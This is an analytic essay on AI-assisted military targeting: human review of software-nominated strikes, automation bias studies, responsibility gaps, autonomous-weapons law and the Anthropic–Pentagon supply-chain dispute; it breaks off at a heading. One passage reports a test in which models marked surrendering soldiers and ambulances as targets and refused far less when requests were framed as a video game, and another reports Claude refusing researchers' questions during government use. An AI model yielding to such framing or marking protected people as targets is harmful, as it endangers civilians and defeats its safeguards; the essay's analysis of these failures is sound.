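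Comparing a model with commanders requires a standard for which decisions are "unjustified", and in the hard cases there isn't an agreed one. Training the model on expert answers doesn't provide one, because experts can disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible response engaged four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and marked the right response. The program then inferred a rule that explained all of her choices. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it predicted what its own trainer would advise.

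A language model learns from millions of authors and from the graders its developer employs, so it is harder to say whose judgement it predicts. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may draw on incompatible moral views from one answer to the next. A developer could train it to apply one view consistently, but an army that used the model everywhere would then apply one company's choice of w, or something equivalent to it, in every strike. Disagreement among commanders leads to some unfair decisions, but their mistakes are not all in the same direction.

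The argument that models improve the quality of decisions is strongest where a standard exists for judging those decisions. A model improves decisions if it rejects a plan when a less deadly one would achieve the same aim, or points out that an officer has treated two identical cases differently. Neither task requires it to decide what a life is worth, and it can do both as an adviser, without the authority to approve a strike.

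Weizenbaum's position doesn't depend on how intelligent models become. He could still object that models lack compassion and wisdom even if they made better decisions than people by every available measure. One defence of this position is that a person about to die is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is, whether or not anyone can be blamed afterwards. Following this principle does little harm when a person and a model would decide equally well. But if using the model would save a hundred civilians a year, following the principle would mean letting those hundred people die, and most of them would presumably reject it.

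Weizenbaum's own examples show how hard it is to draw such a line in advance. He also opposed technologies whose side effects were irreversible and not fully foreseeable. His example, according to Stephen Downes, was automatic speech recognition. Millions of people now use it to dictate messages, but it also makes mass surveillance of telephone calls much cheaper, so he was not obviously wrong about the side effects.

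## When human approval is a real check

Armed forces that use AI to prepare strikes often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person approves every target. The protection this gives depends on whether that person can notice a wrong target and stop the strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

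A person who is supposed to correct a machine needs:

1. enough time to examine the case
2. information that doesn't come from the machine or from the data it used
3. the skill to recognise an error
4. the authority to refuse
5. no penalty for refusing, even if the refusal turns out to have been unnecessary.

If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. An expert with a whole day and full authority will still approve a strike on a school if the building is listed as a barracks in every document she has.

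### How much time each target gets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, uses this figure to argue that existing review processes were not built for that pace.

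A reviewer would have only 86 seconds if a single team examined all the targets one after another. If k teams work in parallel on N targets, then

time per target = k · 24 hours / N

Twenty teams would have about 29 minutes for each target. To spend an hour on each, the command would need 42 teams working around the clock, or about 125 teams working eight-hour shifts.

The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happens on the day of the strikes. Staff can examine a fixed site such as a naval base weeks earlier, which gives them more time, but the information can then go out of date. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. Zee News, relaying a Bloomberg report, does say that staff cut much of the work on the Iran target lists from hours to minutes by using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence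 from many sources.

Teams can spend more time on difficult targets. Twenty teams have 28,800 minutes a day between them. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 900 simple targets, they have more than two and a half hours for each of the other 100. This works if somebody can tell which targets are difficult, but an outdated record can make a difficult target look simple. The main US targeting database reportedly still listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a quick sort would probably have classed it as simple.

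### Errors that reviewers can and cannot find

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors leave four wrong targets on the list, and reviewers who catch 30% leave 14. These rates are illustrative and assume the reviewers have some way to see each error.

If an error comes from a database that the reviewers also rely on, the database will confirm the machine's answer. Let E be the number of wrong targets, s the share of them caused by the shared database, and c the share of the other errors that reviewers catch. Then

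wrong targets left = E · [s + (1 − s) · (1 − c)]

| Errors caused by the shared database | Left if c = 80% | Left if c = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| 15 of 20 | 16 | 18 or 19 |
| 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, even perfectly careful reviewers catch no errors. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help, because both will read the same wrong entry and accept it. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 4% if they worked independently.

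Something similar happened before the Minab strike. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer could have found the mistake with that note, a recent photograph or the school's website, but not by spending an extra hour with the targeting database.

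The approval rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. If they never reject a correct target, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 984 of the 1,000 targets, those who catch 30% approve 994, and those who check nothing approve all of them. Individual teams also have little chance to learn from experience. If 20 teams share the work, each sees 50 targets and has about a 36% chance of seeing no wrong ones. After several such days, a team may stop looking carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more errors of this kind with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

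### When refusing is costly

An officer may have doubts about a target and approve it anyway. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong, A the cost to the officer of taking the blame for a mistaken strike, d the chance that anybody traces the mistake to that officer, and R the personal cost of refusing a correct target. An officer who thought only of their own career would refuse when

p · d · A > (1 − p) · R

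If there is a 30% chance that the target is wrong and a 10% chance of being blamed for striking a wrong target, refusing is better for the officer only if the blame would be more than 23 times as bad for them as an unnecessary refusal. Most officers presumably also care about the people at the site, but the formula shows how an institution can discourage refusals without forbidding them, by treating each one as a delay that needs an explanation and rarely investigating strikes.

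War on the Rocks argues that commanders have every reason to want better safeguards because their careers, and possibly their liberty, are at risk. That is true only if mistakes come to light. Official procedures can also undermine careful review. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army tells staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, they will make errors even if none of them is personally biased.

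### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most test rounds, they gave an answer, received advice supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

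People who knew least about AI changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. This is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course will produce good reviewers.

However, these percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

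In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

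This suggests that military education may help, but cadets are not serving officers. They volunteered for a 12-minute survey in which nobody's life depended on the answer. The civilian data is also three years older, from a time when people had less experience with AI. The experiment didn't test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, which matters at least as much in targeting.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high because the analysis seems to count people who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so they should have received advice in about 1,580 easier rounds. The analysis contains 1,592 rounds, which suggests that it includes those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first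 answer.

The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this difference as a sign of well-founded trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

Experiments with doctors have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

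| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Because the suggestions were simulated, the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

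Training people to use AI critically doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. Half the doctors received the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

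If the flawed advice had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the difference in the other three was about 28 points. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't separate the effect of receiving bad advice on those cases from the effect of losing good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals which does show that bad advice causes harm of its own. Wrong recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no recommendations.

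Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard found that an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of 227 radiologists, but that giving them its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Kahn and colleagues cite a military example from 1988, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane, but the crew rejected the output.

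A good remedy therefore makes reviewers doubt wrong recommendations more than right ones. If reviewers became suspicious of everything and also rejected 10% of the 980 correct targets, they would stop 98 lawful strikes, some of which might have protected soldiers or civilians.

### Changing how people review

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, even doctors, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. In military targeting, an analyst would label a building from recent images before seeing the software's label. Any disagreement would then be on record, and somebody would have to resolve it.

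The evidence that this improves the final decision is weaker. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's view first did significantly better. The researchers had not planted any errors and the model was usually right, so deferring to it was a good strategy. We therefore can't tell from this result which order is better for catching errors.

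The trial also found that the AI's opinion was less independent when it saw the doctor's view first. Its analysis then included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI gave its view first. A targeting team that records its own view first therefore needs to keep it from the software until the software has finished its analysis.

Another remedy is to show reviewers the reasons against a target, such as the age of the latest image, a playground in the courtyard or the lack of a second source. Each gives the reviewer something to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that ordinary explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For example, a fluent explanation of why a building is a barracks can make a wrong label more convincing.

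The evidence for this is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Everett and colleagues built a system that listed where the doctor and the AI disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. Doctors scored seven to ten percentage points higher with it than with conventional resources alone. An earlier trial with an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement. But the system changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much the counterarguments contributed.

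A command can also plant known errors among the real cases, as airport security does by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Planting errors measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the approval rate can't do. Suppose each team receives ten planted errors and must find at least six. A team that catches 80% of errors will fail this test about 3% of the time, and one that catches 30% will pass about 5% of the time.

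None of the trials above tested whether planting errors also makes people more careful, but planting them would at least end the long runs in which every target is correct. If each of the 20 teams received five planted targets a day on top of 50 real ones, the time per target would fall moderately, from 29 to 26 minutes. The planted errors have to resemble the dangerous ones, so some should be sites whose database entry is wrong but whose true use is visible elsewhere. The command also needs a reliable way to remove any planted target that a team approves, because a fake target that reaches a weapon would itself cause a disaster.

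The simplest way to protect reviewers' time is to limit how many cases they handle. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when they had less time and a more obscured view of the aircraft. This is weak evidence that reviewers need more time, because the experiment doesn't separate the effects of time and visibility, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake.

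A limit on approvals would slow attacks. If every review took an hour, 20 teams could approve at most 480 targets a day, less than half the pace of the first day in Iran. Commanders who need to destroy air defences before the enemy can move them may consider this unacceptable. They could set a lower limit for fixed sites near civilians, where a delay matters least, and a higher one for missile launchers in open country.

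### Letting software check the targets

Defenders of AI in targeting reply that software can improve checking as well as speed it up. War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", a system that keeps testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven for a narrower job. According to a person familiar with the matter cited by Zee News, the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. Software suits this task well because it can compare the date of every record with the date of the latest image for a thousand sites, which tired people do badly.

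The best experimental support again comes from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the rating. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

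The benefit could be smaller in practice. The researchers invented the errors, so the three other models were unlikely to make them too. Real errors often come from gaps in training material that many models share. A second model that reads the same outdated database as the first will make the same mistake, just as a second person would.

A tool with access to fresh images could help reviewers catch many more wrong targets. In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 wrong targets come from the database, and reviewers leave 16 on the list. If the tool flags 12 of those 15 and reviewers act on ten of those flags, six wrong targets remain. If the tool also flags 10% of the correct targets, reviewers have 110 flags to examine. Twenty teams could spend an hour on each flag and finish in five and a half hours, which would still leave 25 minutes for every other target.

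Reviewers may mistake the absence of a flag for proof that a target is sound. Before the Minab strike, some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly expected Maven to identify outdated intelligence, which Palantir says is not its responsibility.

In the example, suppose the tool makes reviewers complacent and they catch only 30% of the other five errors instead of 80%. That leaves eight or nine wrong targets, still far fewer than 16. But if the tool flags only three of the 15 outdated records, 15 or 16 wrong targets are left even if reviewers act on every flag, so nearly all the benefit disappears. The value of Palantir's tools therefore depends on their catch rate, which the company's customers need to know.

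The same unnamed person said the tools have so far found "some anomalies". Palantir also has reasons to present them favourably. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects the company's new focus on civilian protection with the challenge of a divided Washington. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in US operations in Somalia, though those operations took place long before Palantir added the new tools.

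A command could test human approval directly by planting errors. It could alter the records of sites whose use it knows, then count how many the tool flags and how many the staff stop, with and without the tool.

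## Responsibility, law and the case for and against delegating lethal decisions

A military command can measure how many wrong targets its reviewers miss, but it still has to decide who should be held responsible for the resulting deaths and whether it may leave decisions to strike to a machine.

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about delegating lethal decisions since the 2000s, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses the target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

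### Who is to blame when a machine kills

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in his 2007 article "Killer Robots", imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have signalled their surrender. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They also couldn't predict everything that a learning system would do.
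3. The commander can't, because the weapon chose the target. The more autonomous it is, the less control the commander has.
4. The machine can't, because it doesn't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is left to blame, so armies should not use such weapons.

A harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible is now known as a responsibility gap.

The usual reply is that the commander answers for deploying the weapon. Suppose tests show that it attacks the wrong target 1% of the time. A commander who plans 1,000 attacks can expect about ten to be on the wrong target. He doesn't know which ten, but he has chosen to accept that number, and we can blame him if it was too high. If nobody tested the weapon in conditions like those he sent it into, we can blame him for using it without knowing the rate.

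This reply makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it. A commander may use a well-tested weapon within its limits, and it may still fail in a way that no test revealed. That could be called an accident, like a shell with a faulty fuse, but the description doesn't fit Sparrow's example well, because the aircraft worked properly and picked the surrendering soldiers as its target. Whether that difference matters morally depends on whether a machine really makes choices, which is as disputed as whether a model can judge. A state can at least compensate the soldiers' families without first finding someone to blame.

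American military law treats the question much as the reply does. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the strike on the Minab school with CNN's Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. He said an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

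In that case, people who never saw the strike request may be to blame. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former target analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. He said in a documentary that analysts routinely warned their superiors about database records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required a new check every three to five years. If his account is right, the agency's leaders knew the records were out of date and accepted it.

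Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI leaves legal responsibility in place but makes it harder to attribute, because investigators struggle to trace what information was available and who ignored it. Record-keeping could close much of this practical gap. An army could log which database entry, model version and person contributed to each approval.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will. She argues that the human operator of an automated system often serves as a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the people who designed or bought the system escape blame.

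An officer with a minute to approve a target from an outdated database is in this position. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The official could reply to Elish that the chain of command includes the generals who set the pace, and that an operator who could never be blamed would have less reason to check. Both points are sound, but they support dividing blame according to how much control each person had. The operator should answer for errors they had the time, information and authority to stop. Whoever set the pace or neglected the database should answer for the rest.

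### Whether killing requires a human decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, object to autonomous weapons on grounds of human dignity as well. They argue that killing a person is legitimate only if somebody has considered the reasons for and against it. A machine compares sensor readings with a description of a target. It may hit a lawful target, but nobody has treated the victim as a person whose death needs a reason.

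Critics reply that ordinary war rarely meets this standard. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away doesn't consider the individuals in it, and soldiers who kill at close range may do so out of hatred. A defender of the standard can answer that a human being at least decided to attack that particular trench and could have called it off. The disagreement is then about how specific the decision has to be, since a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a valley for an hour has also made a decision, though a less specific one.

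The dignity argument applies only to attacks on people, so it does not require a human to decide whether to shoot down an unmanned missile. The ICRC's current proposals partly reflect this distinction. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target humans or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest.

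The dignity argument against autonomous weapons also applies to some decisions that humans formally make, though its supporters don't always draw this conclusion. An officer who approves a name on a software-generated list after a few seconds has considered the victim's life no more than a sensor would.

### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case in favour of autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine has none of these motives. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. Arkin proposed adding a separate program, an "ethical governor", to block any attack that would break the laws of war. He claimed only that such a machine might eventually behave better than people do, not that it would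 be perfect.

Current models lack the motives that Arkin worries about, but they make other mistakes. In the Vals AI test, several marked surrendering soldiers as targets, and Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances. Whether they marked targets also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. NDTV reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 36% of its answers to plain requests and in 82% when the researchers claimed the exercise was a video game. When they restyled the same images to look like game graphics, Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one sequence fell from about 90% to about 20%.

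These results don't refute Arkin, who had purpose-built weapons in mind, not commercial models. But his governor can block an attack on surrendering soldiers only if the machine recognises that they are surrendering, which is one of the things the models got wrong. A fair test of his claim, which Vals did not run, would show the same scenes to soldiers and machines and count the wrongful attacks by each.

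Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths, since

wrongful strikes = number of strikes × share that are wrong

If software halves the share of strikes that are wrongful but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises by half. AI has already increased the volume of strikes. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said that the limited ability to gather and analyse data used to restrict the pace of operations in Afghanistan. His command later built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Defenders of such systems can reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner and save lives, which a count of wrongful strikes leaves out. That may be true of some wars, but it is a claim about strategy that a machine's accuracy does not support.

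Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing machines with people, because in practice the two produce the result together. They would instead compare an army's whole targeting process with and without the software.

### The argument from speed

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. Many officers conclude that waiting for human approval is dangerous. A military that requires approval may lose to one that lets machines decide, and defeat could kill more people than mistakes by its own machines would have.

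This is most convincing for missile defence. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 24 kilometres away and flies at 800 metres a second arrives in

24,000 / 800 = 30 seconds

If the ship's own interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach a safe distance, the crew has 15 seconds to identify the missile and decide. If several missiles arrive at once, the crew has less time. Waiting may lose the ship, while firing by mistake will usually waste an interceptor.

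People can still make the important decisions beforehand by choosing when to switch the system on and which objects it may attack. A minimum target speed of 600 metres a second, for example, would exclude airliners, which fly at about 250. It would also exclude slower missiles, so the crew would need another defence against those. Defensive weapons can cause terrible harm too, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner and killed its passengers, described earlier.

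The argument from speed is weakest for planned strikes. A building doesn't move, and if staff have had two weeks to study it, another hour adds 0.3% to the time. The benefit of speed there is being able to hit more targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces hit about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran campaign, and that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of them. They also cite a reported ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, giving each target an hour's review would take 1,000 teams working around the clock.

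High volume has military value when an army has to destroy an enemy's air defences on the first night, but far less when the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week. Other tasks fall in between, such as hunting a mobile launcher that will move within minutes or guiding a drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

The conclusion that officers draw from competition is also weaker if both sides remove human approval, because neither then gains an advantage in speed and both have less time to catch errors. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement to keep human approval. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a drone can't see the software and procedures that determine whether a person approves each attack. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could increasingly reach armed groups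 and criminals, against whom faster armies would be little help.

### The American directive and the nuclear pledges

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to every attack, whatever technology an army uses. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its military manual contains a similar duty.

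The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is a 2023 Pentagon directive. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

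Lyngaas reports that the directive is still in effect and leaves open what "appropriate" means. The requirement applies to a weapon's design and doesn't oblige anyone to approve each target. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the type of target, and then lets the weapon find individual targets, could plausibly comply.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised more than this, telling a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. He was describing current practice, which a later secretary could change without rewriting the directive.

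Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves North Korea and Israel. Other states can't easily verify these pledges, which cover only the final decision. A model could still write the assessment or the list of options that a president reads. Even if the model gave the president a single, unstable recommendation, the president would still be in control as the pledge defines it.

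### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties can adopt a new protocol only if they all agree. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

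The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*, attributes the talks' failure to Russian objections during an all-night session.

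The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

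Supporters of a treaty could also work through the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need unanimity. In October 2026, one of its committees approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations. States have already negotiated treaties against landmines and cluster bombs outside the 1980 convention. The major military powers stayed out of both, and they would probably stay out of a new one. A treaty without them could still stigmatize the weapons, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use them.

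### Systems that only recommend

A decision-support system, such as Palantir's Maven, gathers information, ranks targets or recommends an action while a person formally decides. Because a person approves each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, even if it found the target, supplied the evidence and suggested the attack. Rules written for autonomous weapons therefore mostly don't apply to it.

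| Rule | What it covers | Effect on decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Every attack | Commanders must verify targets as far as feasible; no specific limit on AI |
| US directive of 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Covers the weapon, not the software that proposed the target |
| Nuclear pledges of seven states | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None on analysis or advice |
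| Geneva talks | Autonomous weapons | None so far, and probably little under the current definition |

The general law of war is more flexible than this table suggests, because what counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if an army gets used to approving hundreds of targets a day, a brief look at each may come to seem like all the checking that is feasible, and a standard meant to slow attacks down will loosen to match their speed. They add that relying on records known to be outdated is arguably reckless, so existing law may already forbid some of what happened before the Minab strike.

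Regulators could extend the rules without calling Maven a weapon. They could require a minimum review time, a recent image or a second source for any target that software proposes. Defenders of the present rules would object that the same requirements don't suit every battle. Limiting the requirements to fixed sites near civilians would avoid most of that problem.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

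The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued over the terms. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

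After the talks failed, President Trump and Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products, in actions taken on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The supply chain risk label normally applies to companies with links to foreign adversaries. US forces nevertheless kept using Claude in the Iran war.

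The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early rulings | For Anthropic, 26 March | Against Anthropic, 8 April |
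| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Status in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". She found that the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and was motivated by a desire to make a public example of the company.

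The majority of the Washington court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority also held that the law doesn't require bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

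The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory issue updates. The law firm also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave a broader reason on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, work that the Pentagon's suppliers do. He said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials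 who answer to the president and the public, not a vendor that can withhold its technology, should decide how to conduct a war.

Anthropic sees the designation as punishment for its views. On 13 October it asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. It also complains that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had treated that failure as harmless.

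The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

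Each side has a good point. A model that may refuse in the middle of an operation is unreliable for that operation, and the Vals results show how much refusals can depend on wording. That is a reason to test the model or choose another supplier for the task, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The think tank is right that elected governments should decide how to fight, but a company that declines to sell a product for one use hasn't made that decision for them, as long as they can buy a substitute.

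Neither court had to decide whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The dispute was also largely not about the reported use of Claude in Iran. Sources told CNN that Claude sifted data there to flag potential targets for commanders. That is decision support, which was not one of the two exceptions Anthropic demanded.

### What developers allow

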